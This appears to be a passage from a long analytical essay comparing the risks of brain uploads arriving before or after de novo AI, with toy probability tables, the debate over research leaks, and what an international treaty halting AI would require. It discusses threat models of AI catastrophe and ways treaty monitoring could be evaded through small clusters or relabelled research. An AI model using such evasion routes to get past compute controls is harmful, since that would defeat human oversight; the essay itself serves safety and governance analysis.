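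*Superintelligence 27* adds an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A brain model with one serious error might be useless, and the same model with the error corrected might be as capable as a person. If so, uploads would arrive suddenly. If flawed models are useful, as Shulman fears, uploads could arrive gradually, but the early ones would be untrustworthy. A gradual arrival with trustworthy uploads from the start therefore seems unlikely.

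### Why earlier uploads might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that, broadly speaking, uploads would be safer if they came sooner, because slower processors would make their effects more gradual. When uploading first works, the number of uploads and their speed will depend on the computers available then. The AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads at human speed. If available computing power doubles every two years and the first success comes twenty years after 2026, there will be enough to run about 2 million uploads at human speed, or perhaps 2,000 at a thousand times that speed. A large country could easily absorb 2,000 new workers, but it might not cope with 2 million at once.

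For similar reasons, Hanson worries that delay would increase inequality. With cheaper and faster computers, the first uploaded people could gain centuries of experience and fill the market with proven copies before anyone else was scanned.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, since this would increase the initial number of uploads. Presumably scans would accumulate while neuroscientists were still working on the model, and many different people could start together when it was ready. It would then be harder for one person's copies to take every job or one ambitious person to get far ahead. (Their view of the overall risk also depends on whether owners can keep their computers secure.)

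This is a good reason to prefer early uploads to late ones if everything else stays the same, but it might not. A hurried project is more likely to accept a flawed copy, and an earlier date leaves governments less time to prepare. Hurrying also wouldn't avoid fast hardware now, since the main delay is in biology and AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can. The argument compares early uploads only with later ones, so it can't show that uploads are safer than AI.

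### The second transition

If uploads come first, there are probably two dangerous transitions, because uploads would not make AI obsolete. Bostrom expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology, partly because AIs could pass skills directly to one another, while human minds have to explain things in words. Mature AI would make uploads obsolete for almost everything except preserving particular people, so there may be only one dangerous transition if AI comes first.

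Bostrom gives several reasons why the step to AI might be less dangerous in a world that already has uploads. One is that uploads would be faster and more numerous than biological people, so AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. He doesn't give this reason much weight, because AI's advantage could still be large. It would count for more if the uploads were also cleverer than most people, either because they had been enhanced or because the project had chosen very able people to upload.

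The leading project might also gain a lot of time. In Bostrom's example, it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its uploads are patient and cooperative and run 100,000 times faster than people. They could spend 50,000 subjective years making AI safe before any competing upload existed. If the project used those six months to form a singleton, it could give the uploads as long as they needed.

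The hardware for this looks a long way off, because a single upload at that speed would need at least 2 billion chips, fifty times the number forecast to exist at the end of 2026. But even a hundredfold speed-up would turn a six-month lead over competitors into fifty years of work. That would be very valuable if it all went into safety research, but a company with such a lead might prefer to use it to make money.

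Bostrom concludes that the step to AI would probably be less risky after uploads, but that it is very unclear whether developing uploads and then AI is less risky overall than going straight to AI. He thinks developing uploads first should appeal only to someone who is quite pessimistic about how biological people would manage AI.

The sum shows why pessimism matters. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the risk from uploads if they come first, and *b* the risk from the later step to AI if the world survives the uploads. The total risk with uploads first is

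e + (1 − e)b.

With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *e* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.2, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is lower than 0.5. Uploads first is safer whenever *b* is less than (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), which here is 0.375. The table gives this limit for other values.

| Risk from uploads (*e*) | Limit on *b* if *a* = 0.2 | Limit on *b* if *a* = 0.5 | Limit on *b* if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
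| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | Never better | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | Never better | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe should welcome uploads even if they are dangerous and make the later step to AI only slightly safer. Someone who puts the AI risk at 20% and the upload risk at 10% should welcome uploads only if they cut the AI risk almost in half. If uploads are at least as dangerous as going straight to AI, developing them first can't reduce the total risk, however safe they make the later step.

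The two risks are also connected. The world might survive the arrival of uploads but be left with an upload population that competition had made reckless or indifferent to biological people. Suppose this happens in 40% of the worlds that survive, and *b* is 0.7 in those worlds and 0.2 in the rest. The average value of *b* is then 0.4, and the total risk with uploads first is 0.52, slightly worse than going straight to AI. An estimate of *b* that assumes wise and patient uploads will work on AI safety should therefore include the chance that they will no longer be wise and patient by then.

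### Outcomes worse than extinction

The sum counts every catastrophe as equally bad, but some people object that an upload disaster could be worse than extinction. An AI that is indifferent to people would probably kill them, because it has no reason to keep them alive and suffering. Human beings can be vengeful and cruel, and an uploaded tyrant could keep his enemies alive for as long as he liked. *3. Uploading* warns that torture and thought police would work far better in a virtual world. Hanson noted that torturing an upload would leave no physical evidence, and that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might turn it into millions of slaves in hidden places.

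This concern matters most to people who care above all about preventing suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* discusses whether an AI inspired by human minds or a rogue AI would cause more suffering, and why work to reduce the risks of brain emulation appeals to such people.

But careful attempts at friendly AI could also produce outcomes worse than extinction if they often come close but fail. An almost friendly AI keeps people alive because its goals are close to what they value, but a small error about what is good for them might make their lives dreadful. An AI built with no thought for people is less likely to keep them alive. Uploads could also fail in milder ways. A superintelligence that began as a person and lost only some of her values might create a future that is far from ideal but much better than none.

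A rough calculation shows that these extreme cases could change which order is better. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 points, extinction 0, and an outcome much worse than extinction −1,000. The risks of catastrophe are still 0.5 for AI first and 0.36 for uploads first. If 0.5% of the catastrophes with AI first are of the worst kind, that order scores 47.5. Uploads first scores about 57 if 2% of its catastrophes are of the worst kind, but only 46 if 5% are. The ranking reverses at about 4.6%, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 2% from 5%.

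## Whether research on uploads speeds up unsafe AI

The last section compared a risk of 0.36 if uploads come first with 0.5 if AI comes first, assuming that uploads do arrive. But uploads require research, and AI developers can read what the researchers publish. If that research brings unsafe AI closer, it does most of its harm in worlds where uploads arrive too late to help, which on most forecasts are nearly all worlds.

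### What an AI developer could take

Upload researchers need scans of the brain's wiring, models of how its cells behave, and enough theory to fill in what nobody can measure. AI developers might be able to use each of these long before anyone creates an upload.

A scan shows how circuits are arranged. If the same arrangement appears all over the cortex (the outer layer of the brain, which does much of the thinking), an AI developer might guess that it does something useful and imitate it. Models of cells are probably more useful, because they include the rules by which synapses change when an animal learns. A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions, and the child's brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A company would pay a great deal to know how the brain manages this, but it wouldn't need any particular person's memories. Theory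 may be the most valuable. A learning rule that holds across the whole cortex would save upload researchers from measuring billions of cells separately, and an AI developer could write the same rule into a program.

AI developers can also take one useful part of this research and train the rest, whereas an upload works only if nearly everything is right at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload depends on ten discoveries, that any one of three of them would help AI developers, and that researchers have an even chance of making each one by 2050. If the discoveries are independent, there is about a 0.1% chance that researchers make all ten and an 87.5% chance that they make at least one of the useful three. Progress on one problem often helps with others, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it would still be large.

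The most dangerous knowledge would probably come late in the project. There is little sign that the fly and worm models described earlier have helped anyone build better AI, and one likely reason is that they can't learn. AI developers would most like to know how the brain learns, which is also what neuroscientists find hardest to study. So early work on microscopes and tracing software may help AI developers very little.

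### The 2011 workshop

After the 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) held a two-day workshop that asked, among other questions, whether humanity should speed up the technologies that lead to emulation. The group's best guess was that it should not.

This doesn't contradict Salamon's 2009 poll, which was about what would happen if emulation worked, not about whether to push the research.

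The 2011 participants put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, whether or not its builders were trying to make it friendly. Wei Dai wondered whether this figure included partial wins, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and nothing else. He and Nesov were more pessimistic. If every other outcome counts as a catastrophe, 14% implies a risk of 86%, and someone who puts the risk that high should strongly favor uploads if she thinks they are achievable.

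But the workshop's participants thought that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before uploads. They then used timing as the tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were nearly balanced. They judged that a push for uploads would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that sooner was probably worse. The institute acknowledges in its report many shortcomings in how it gathered these opinions, so the verdict is best read as a tentative judgement by people who had thought about the question for two days.

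One reader of the report doubted that neuromorphic AI would come so early. He suggested that someone who can simulate a neuron may be about as far from building a mind as someone who can make a transistor. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will manage its simpler parts first. These advantages are real, but they haven't been enough so far. Neuroscientists have had a good mathematical model of how a nerve cell fires since 1952, and no one has built an intelligent machine with it.

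Wei Dai also asked whether the argument from timing counted against speeding up de novo AI. A member of the institute agreed and said that Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already recommended against doing so. That recommendation applies differential technological development, the policy of speeding protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Wei Dai concluded that one could look for the parts of emulation research that help neuromorphic AI least. He guessed, without claiming to know the field well, that emulation had more such topics than work on friendly AI did. He had mostly stopped his own research on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI.

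Bostrom shares the workshop's concern. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his view that emulation is "coupled" with neuromorphic AI, so people who try to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI, which would probably be bad. For example, a developer who copied the brain's way of learning without its drives would have a machine that learned like a person but had different goals. A developer who copied a mechanism only because it worked might also not know what it would do in a more powerful system.

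### Why half an upload might be worse than none

The 2026 essay on net harm develops this worry into a general argument against research aimed at uploads. Its author would welcome a finished upload, who might get humanity through the danger from AI, but objects to the partial progress that would come first. The author writes that solving nearly all the problems would be great but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a programme that makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

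The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial brain emulation. Researchers will almost certainly have many partial emulations before they have an upload, because some features of the brain are much harder to study than others. Some regions are hard to reach, some cells are rare, and some processes take days instead of milliseconds. The author imagines an exception in which a scanning project produces no data for the first 95% of the work and then all of it at once. Such a project would have no data to leak until near the end, but neuroscience has never worked like that.

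AI companies would then use the results, since their business is finding profitable uses for ideas about intelligence. The author cites AI safety research as a precedent, arguing that the safety researchers who worked in public on the ideas behind AI sped up its development and still didn't learn how to make it safe. How much they sped it up is hard to measure, but training on people's ratings, mentioned earlier, is one example of work that did.

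The author worries much less about ordinary neuroscience. It probably won't uncover the brain's main learning methods any time soon, because most neuroscientists are working on something else. An upload project would have to look for those methods, so on this view it would make the research more dangerous even though its goal is safe.

Upload researchers could try to avoid the hardest measurements by training the missing parts. Zanichelli and colleagues cite two models of the fly's brain whose makers set some of the parameters in this way, one by how well the model did a task and the other by how well it matched overall behaviour. Nobody minds if a simulated fly becomes less authentic. In a human model, training would not only make the copy less like the person but also show every AI company how to turn a partial emulation into a more capable machine. (The author concedes that this may read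 too much into the 2025 report, which would rather infer each cell's behaviour from its visible structure.)

A project might also try to keep the dangerous knowledge secret or avoid producing it.

The author thinks one rich, secretive organisation could in principle do all the work and publish nothing until it had an upload, but finds this implausible. Even on the more hopeful estimates, scanning one brain would take thousands of microscopes, so suppliers and staff would know a good deal about the project. Staff who change jobs can take that knowledge with them, and hearing that something works can be enough to make other teams try it.

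Every practical proposal for an upload saves effort by understanding some part of the brain well enough to simplify it. In theory, researchers could instead scan every atom of a brain, run the result, and learn nothing general from it. If it failed, they would close the project and share none of the work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's drives work, compares this approach to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time, which is too slow to run the 1972 game Pong in real time on today's fastest machines. Even if the approach worked, people who could copy a whole cortex could also copy a small piece of one and train it.

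**Leaving out learning.** A project could model only the brain's fast electrical activity and ignore the slow chemistry by which it learns. This would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach, but the resulting mind, though it might be accurate for a minute, couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. The author guesses that a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

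The essay is persuasive that useful partial emulations would very likely come before complete ones. But they wouldn't necessarily help AI developers, who would have to find something in them better than their present methods and get it working on their own hardware. The author admits that partial emulations might be much harder to exploit than the essay assumes, and also admits to having formed these opinions recently and not being an expert in neuroscience.

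The author also allows an exception if a company has already discovered how the brain learns but hasn't yet turned the discovery into a powerful AI. An upload project would then have little left to leak. It could use the company's discovery, fill in the human wiring map, and try to finish before the company built its AI, though that might leave very little time.

### Mapping what makes people kind

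Byrnes agrees with much of this. He guesses that research on whole brain emulation, if announced without details, will do more harm than good. But he holds this view weakly and would ask what the researchers plan to measure, because he thinks one kind of brain research is among the most promising ways to improve AI safety.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, he believes, runs one large, fairly uniform learning method. This is the dangerous part to understand, because a developer could reproduce it in software. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, includes regions such as the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. There, a few thousand small groups of neurons produce people's innate drives. Some keep track of loneliness, for example, and others are presumably involved in compassion. If people can be kind because of how the Steering Subsystem works, then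 an AI that resembles a human closely enough could be kind for the same reason, provided somebody finds out what it is.

Byrnes estimates that neuroscientists, mostly graduate students in a handful of laboratories, carefully describe about ten of these groups each year. If there are 3,000 groups, describing them all at that rate would take 300 years. A complete wiring map wouldn't explain compassion by itself, but it would show which groups connect to which and so help researchers choose the ones to study first.

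The same map would include the cortex. Byrnes thinks this adds little danger, because the same circuits repeat throughout the cortex. Thousands of small studies have already examined these standard circuits, and atlases already record gene activity in every kind of cell in the mouse's cortex. A map of the whole brain is unlikely to reveal much about a small piece of cortex that modestly funded studies haven't already measured. He also distinguishes what an animal knows from how it works out something new. A snapshot of its synapses might reveal what it knows, but only learning how it works out new things would give AI developers something they lack.

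The first of the essay's two replies concerns funders. Many researchers have promised a lot of safety in return for a small acceleration of AI. The results have been bad, and funders could not tell in advance which researchers to believe. The essay compares this to a used-car lot that probably has a few bargains, where a buyer who can't recognise them should go elsewhere. Byrnes answers that a history of bad arguments is a reason to examine the next one closely, and that acceleration should count heavily against research without automatically ruling it out. He says that nobody could publish any work on AI safety under a standard that forbids any acceleration, and that a well-known paper on logical uncertainty, which the essay's author helped to write, would fail it. The author agrees, and now thinks the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

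The other reply is more fundamental. The author expects research on goals to be safe only insofar as it avoids the main questions about how intelligence works, but such research probably can't explain how an AI would keep good goals while changing itself. Byrnes thinks requiring such an explanation asks too much. People hand over the world to each new generation without proof that it will keep their values, and hope that decent dispositions will be enough. An AI with a decent disposition might be the best anyone can achieve.

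Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about evidence. Two projects can both study brains and still have very different effects, so it makes sense to ask what each would reveal. But his case depends heavily on what sort of AI people build. Knowledge of human drives would be most valuable if powerful AI learns roughly as a brain does, and it might help much less with a language model. Cheap mapping is also awkward for his case, because once the cost of a wiring map has fallen a thousandfold, a company that wants the cortex's learning method can buy one too.

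Byrnes wants the map because people might learn from it how to give an AI good drives. He would want it even if nobody ever uploaded a person, so none of this makes a case for uploads.

### How much AI owes to brains so far

Early AI researchers learned from the brain. The artificial neuron began in 1943 as a simplified model of a real one, and the layered networks that recognise images were partly inspired by experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Recent AI has drawn less on neuroscience. Developers made language models powerful mainly with new network designs, more chips and more text, and measurements of brains contributed little. At a workshop in August 2025, neuroscientists and AI researchers still described their fields as only loosely connected. They wanted to bring the two closer, particularly in robotics, language and learning.

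The essay on net harm also reports an impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. Another explanation is that engineers don't need to understand brains to build AI. Both explanations fit the record so far, but they differ on what would follow from a successful upload project, which would by definition take neuroscience much further than it has ever gone. Such a project would probably pass more ideas to AI if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

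Flourish, the startup with $500 million to spend on brain-inspired AI, is betting heavily on the first explanation. One of its neuroscientists says the company wants to collect data at several scales, from very small structures upward, to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish doesn't need to reproduce a person, and it would presumably welcome any better scanning methods that others published. So the essay's claim that somebody would take up partial emulations no longer depends on guessing what AI companies might do. Nobody knows whether Flourish will find such an algorithm, or whether the algorithm would beat existing methods.

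The essay rejects the argument that upload research does little extra harm because Flourish will make the same discoveries anyway. It argues that another organisation's bad project doesn't make one's own harmless, and that a particularly able team might get further than Flourish would. If companies like Flourish have roughly a 30% chance of finding the brain's learning methods in time to matter, an upload project's discovery of them would be redundant 30% of the time, which reduces the expected harm by only 30%.

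A broader objection is that AI companies are advancing quickly without relying on brain research. If language models lead to superintelligence within ten years, brain research may have no time to make matters worse, but it would also have no time to produce an upload. Such a short timeline would reduce both the harm and the benefit of the research, so it gives little indication of which is larger.

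Some funders have decided that the work is worth the risk. *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) describes neurotechnology as a possible defence against AI that recent progress in AI has made more urgent. Foresight Institute gives $5 million a year in research grants for this purpose and runs a $1 million prize for progress on low-fidelity emulations. Flourish's money would pay for a hundred years of those grants. The essay on net harm warns about this kind of emulation, which reproduces some of what the brain does but falls well short of a person. For Byrnes, the danger would depend on whether the emulation could work out anything new. He would see little danger in one that could only repeat what its original already knew, since language models already do that.

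### When a push is worth the leak

An example in the first section showed that a small leak can cancel the benefit of an upload programme. The same sum works with the last section's risks of 0.5 for AI first and 0.36 for uploads first, and all the inputs are again invented. Suppose uploads have a 1% chance of coming first and a research push would raise that to 3%. Without the push, the total risk of catastrophe is

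0.01 × 0.36 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.4986.

With the push, the risk is 0.03 × 0.36 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.4958. The push lowers the risk by 0.28 percentage points.

Now suppose the research also helps AI developers and raises the risk in the AI-first case by *d*. AI still comes first 97% of the time, so the total risk rises by 0.97*d*. The benefit disappears when *d* reaches 0.0028/0.97, or about 0.29 percentage points. A rise in the AI-first risk from 50% to 50.3% is enough to make the push harmful, and nobody could measure a change that small.

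The limit depends mostly on how much the push improves the chance that uploads come first. If the push raises that chance from *p* to *q*, AI-first risk can rise by at most 0.14(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *q*) without raising the total risk, where 0.14 is the difference between the risk if AI comes first and the risk if uploads do. Each case in the table starts from a 1% chance that uploads come first.

| Chance of uploads first after the push | Fall in total risk if nothing leaks | Rise in AI-first risk that cancels it |
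|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 points | 0.14 points |
| 3% | 0.28 points | 0.29 points |
| 10% | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 80% | 11.1 points | No rise is large enough |

The limit grows faster than the benefit because a successful push also makes it less likely that AI comes first and the leak can do harm. In the last row, the push would still be worth making even if it raised the risk of disaster with AI first from 50% to 100%.

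But a bigger push for uploads probably raises the AI-first risk more. Suppose each percentage point added to the chance of uploads first adds 0.2 points to that risk. Going from 1% to 3% then adds 0.4 points, more than the 0.29 that would cancel the benefit. Going to 15% is worse, raising the total risk from 49.9% to about 50.3%. Going to 30% leaves the total risk unchanged, and going to 50% lowers it to about 47.9%. This resembles the pattern the essay describes, in which a half-hearted effort does harm and only a very large and successful one helps. If each point added only 0.1 points to the AI-first risk, a push of any size would help.

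No effort on the present scale looks capable of getting uploads to 30%. A push could matter more if the two technologies were at similar stages of development. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom thinks this is one of the conditions under which promoting emulation looks better. A long halt in AI development could let uploads catch up. It might also reduce the harm from leaks, if developers weren't allowed to use what they learned.

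The leak is easier to think about as lost preparation time. Suppose each extra year of preparation before powerful AI lowers the AI-first risk by two percentage points. The benefit of the 3% push would then be cancelled if it brought AI forward by about seven and a half weeks. A one-in-twenty chance of bringing AI forward by three years would also be just enough to cancel it. That chance seems too high an estimate for a project to build better microscopes, but not for one to discover how the cortex learns.

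Losing time before AI arrives raises the risk of catastrophe only if people would have used that time to prepare. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, Nesov pointed out that bringing an inevitable catastrophe closer doesn't make it more likely. In a world that was doing nothing useful to prepare for AI, a leak would add little to the risk, though people would have fewer years to live before the disaster. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today also has a reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might save many of them from dying of old age. *Superintelligence 27* counts this as a reason to favour faster progress in general, so the argument doesn't favour uploads over AI.

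The result also depends on the risk if uploads come first. In the last section's example, where competition damaged the uploads' values, the total risk was 0.52. At that level, any push for uploads makes things worse even if nothing leaks. If uploads and every AI they go on to build were perfectly safe, raising the chance that uploads come first from 1% to 3% would reduce the total risk only if AI-first risk rose by less than about one percentage point, because uploads would still be very unlikely to arrive in time.

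The leak could also raise the risk if uploads come first. If AI developers have learned the brain's methods by the time uploads arrive, the uploads have less time to prepare before somebody builds a superintelligent AI. Suppose this raises the risk from that later step from 0.2 to 0.25. The risk with uploads first becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.40, and the 3% push then reduces overall risk only if it raises AI-first risk by less than about 0.2 points.

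The kind of research Byrnes wants gives a different result because it doesn't depend on uploads arriving. Suppose a map of the brain's drives lowers the AI-first risk by one percentage point but leaks enough about the cortex to add back 0.2. The total risk falls by about 0.8 points, nearly three times the reduction from the upload push with no leak. The one-point figure is as much a guess as the other numbers here, and it would be close to zero if future AI has nothing in common with a brain. But such a project can do some good in the 97 or 99 cases out of 100 where AI comes first, while an upload programme can help only in the rest.

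## What governments would have to do for uploads to come first

Research funding alone is unlikely to make uploads arrive first while AI is so far ahead. To give uploads a good chance, governments would have to hold back de novo AI until neuroscience caught up, which would probably take decades on the forecasts given earlier.

### How long the hold would have to last

Djbinder expects AGI between about 2031 and 2036. Schons' most optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and his less optimistic dates are 20 to 50 years later. Copying a particular person would take longer. For even a generic emulation to come first, governments would therefore have to delay AI by at least a dozen years if everything went well, and perhaps by more than sixty.

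This version of the earlier toy calculation adds a hold, a period of years in which governments stop AI completely. After the hold, AI's yearly chance of arriving returns to what it was. As before, uploads are impossible for 20 years and then take another 60 on average, while AI without a hold takes 15 on average from today. The last column shows the results if a well-funded, successful research programme halved both waits for uploads, to 10 and 30 years. All the inputs are invented.

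| Length of the hold on AI | Chance that uploads come first | Same, with both upload waits halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17% |
| 2 years | 6% | 20% |
| 10 years | 10% | 33% |
| 20 years | 20% | 52% |
| 40 years | 43% | 75% |
| 60 years | 59% | 87% |

For uploads to have an even chance of coming first, governments would have to hold AI back for about 48 years without the extra research, or 19 years with it. Funding that research makes a large difference, but mostly if governments also hold AI back.

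The heads of AI companies have asked for much less. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI's goals safer. He added that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In the table, a two-year hold adds less than one percentage point to the chance that uploads come first. But Amodei's purpose is to gain time to study present models, and a year of that could be very useful.

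In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei made a small first commitment that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He points out that if rapid self-improvement needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level, the waiting periods would total twelve weeks.

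Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary just to learn how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither man is trying to give uploads time to arrive first, which would require a longer delay than either proposes.

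### Training runs and chips

No government could delay AI for decades by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

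The report by Scher and his co-authors at MIRI's Technical Governance Team contains the full text of a draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI team envisions a halt lasting "potentially decades", so its draft is a fair guide to what an uploads-first policy would involve, although the team wrote it for a different reason.

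The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and anyone may do smaller ones. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models no larger than some already released by 2025. People could keep using the old models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but further training would be limited to 10^23 operations.

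American and Chinese inspectors would do most of the monitoring. Before a run in the middle range could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be in the building and approve it in writing. They would read the code and check that it used only techniques on an approved list.

Inspectors can check only the runs they know about, so the draft also controls chips. Each country has 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An undeclared cluster of exactly 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

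Intelligence agencies can spot the largest data centres by their size and electricity use, and can probably find those with around 10,000 chips. To find smaller ones, police and regulators would have to use sales records and interviews with technicians. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this would find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few factories could track each chip until somebody installed it in a declared facility.

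Once chips are in a declared facility, inspectors can use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell roughly how people are using the chips. With present methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a site with slow cables can run models but can't do much training.

A country might still cheat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes short-notice "challenge inspections", sanctions, protection for whistleblowers and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. But a challenge inspection requires the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its spies and on the other knowing that a veto would look like an admission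 of cheating.

### How a computing limit wears away

A limit on operations gives less protection each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. After ten years of this, people could match a run of 10^25 operations with

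10^25 / 3^10 = 10^25 / 59,049 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20.

GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. At the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so it could do the later run in two days. By the same arithmetic, governments would have to lower a limit of 16 chips per cluster to one chip within about two and a half years to keep the protection it gives today. Soon after that, they would be inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

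How long a fixed limit lasts depends on the size of the smallest run that would be dangerous with present methods, which nobody knows. If that run takes D operations, the limit is L operations, and methods improve by a factor of r each year, the limit works for log(D/L)/log(r) years. The table sets L to 10^24 and uses two invented values of D.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit lasts, if danger starts at 10^27 | Limit lasts, if danger starts at 10^29 |
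|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 17 years | 28 years |
| 20% | 38 years | 63 years |
| 10% | 72 years | 121 years |

If methods kept improving at the recent rate, the limit would fail long before even Schons' most optimistic date for an emulation. It could last for most of the longer waits only if that progress slowed to about 20% a year or less. Holding AI back long enough for uploads to come first therefore depends more on stopping research than on tracking chips.

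Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would get little warning of another advance like that.

### Research that needs little equipment

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. An international office would sort this research into work allowed under supervision and work that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

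Some of this research is fairly easy to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code for an approved run, that would also be evidence of banned research.

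But tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI. If three of them looked for a new approach on paper and ordinary computers, governments would have almost no way to notice unless one of them talked. Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects are hard to detect. They also say that other approaches to AI are likely to need far less computing power than today's, and that the treaty would not survive if one of those approaches succeeded.

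Steven Byrnes disagrees with the essay on net harm about how much anyone can do to stop such work. Byrnes thinks that stopping AI for good would mean shutting down AI-related basic research worldwide, which he considers extremely unlikely. He points out that people are still allowed to do basic research that could make uranium enrichment cheap or let someone create a plague in a garage, and that it's nobody's job to check. He adds that US export controls on an algorithm were useless and that a court found them unconstitutional.

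The essay accepts that nobody can prevent people from thinking, but argues that a treaty, together with professional norms, public opinion and stigma, could make researchers afraid to discuss or share dangerous ideas and guilty about having them. It predicts that this would delay AI considerably, though the effect wouldn't last anywhere near forever.

Byrnes doubts that society will get even that far. He says people have warned about powerful AI since Alan Turing, and almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close. People may now accept limits on the kind of AI that frightens them, but researchers working on other kinds can exploit that fear. Someone seeking a more powerful successor to language models can tell campaigners that he dislikes language models too, and describe his own work as research on "controllability" or "robustness". Byrnes says that nearly all the researchers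 he considers most dangerous already present their work in ways like these.

The historical record is more mixed than Byrnes suggests. American law has treated data on producing nuclear material as secret since 1946, even when a private citizen discovers it, although the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Scher and colleagues consider American export controls on encryption a useful precedent because the controls held back private work until 1996, while Byrnes, probably referring to the same controls, calls them useless. In 1975 biologists also agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But bomb-makers needed uranium and the biologists wanted to go on working, whereas a new training method may need only a good idea and could make its inventor rich.

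The essay's argument doesn't depend on a perfect ban. Researchers build on one another's published results, and if they stopped publishing, many would waste years rediscovering the same things. That might well reduce yearly improvement from threefold to 50%. It is much more doubtful that it could bring the rate down to 20% and keep it there for forty years, since the stigma would have to last from one generation to the next and one defector can publish to everyone. The essay may be right about a delay of five or ten years, but Byrnes seems right about how long progress would have to be held back for uploads to come first.

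### What would happen to brain research

If governments paused work only on today's kind of AI, emulation research might still produce neuromorphic AI. Companies that could no longer train larger language models would also have a strong reason to develop it.

Some parts of brain research are easy to observe. Microscope makers know who buys their machines, and a government could interview everyone who works on emulation because there are so few of them. But an ordinary laboratory that grows neurons in dishes to study memory loss might discover how the cortex learns. Research funders and ethics boards would know about the experiment but might not see what it meant for AI. Anyone could then test the idea on a few chips.

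MIRI's draft treaty doesn't restrict emulation research at first. It permits work on specific applications such as medicine, which would cover most neuroscience. However, the notes on the treaty's research article list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that the international office might restrict later, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This makes sense for a treaty against superintelligence, but it could end a plan for uploads, because the office would have most reason to stop the work when it was close to succeeding.

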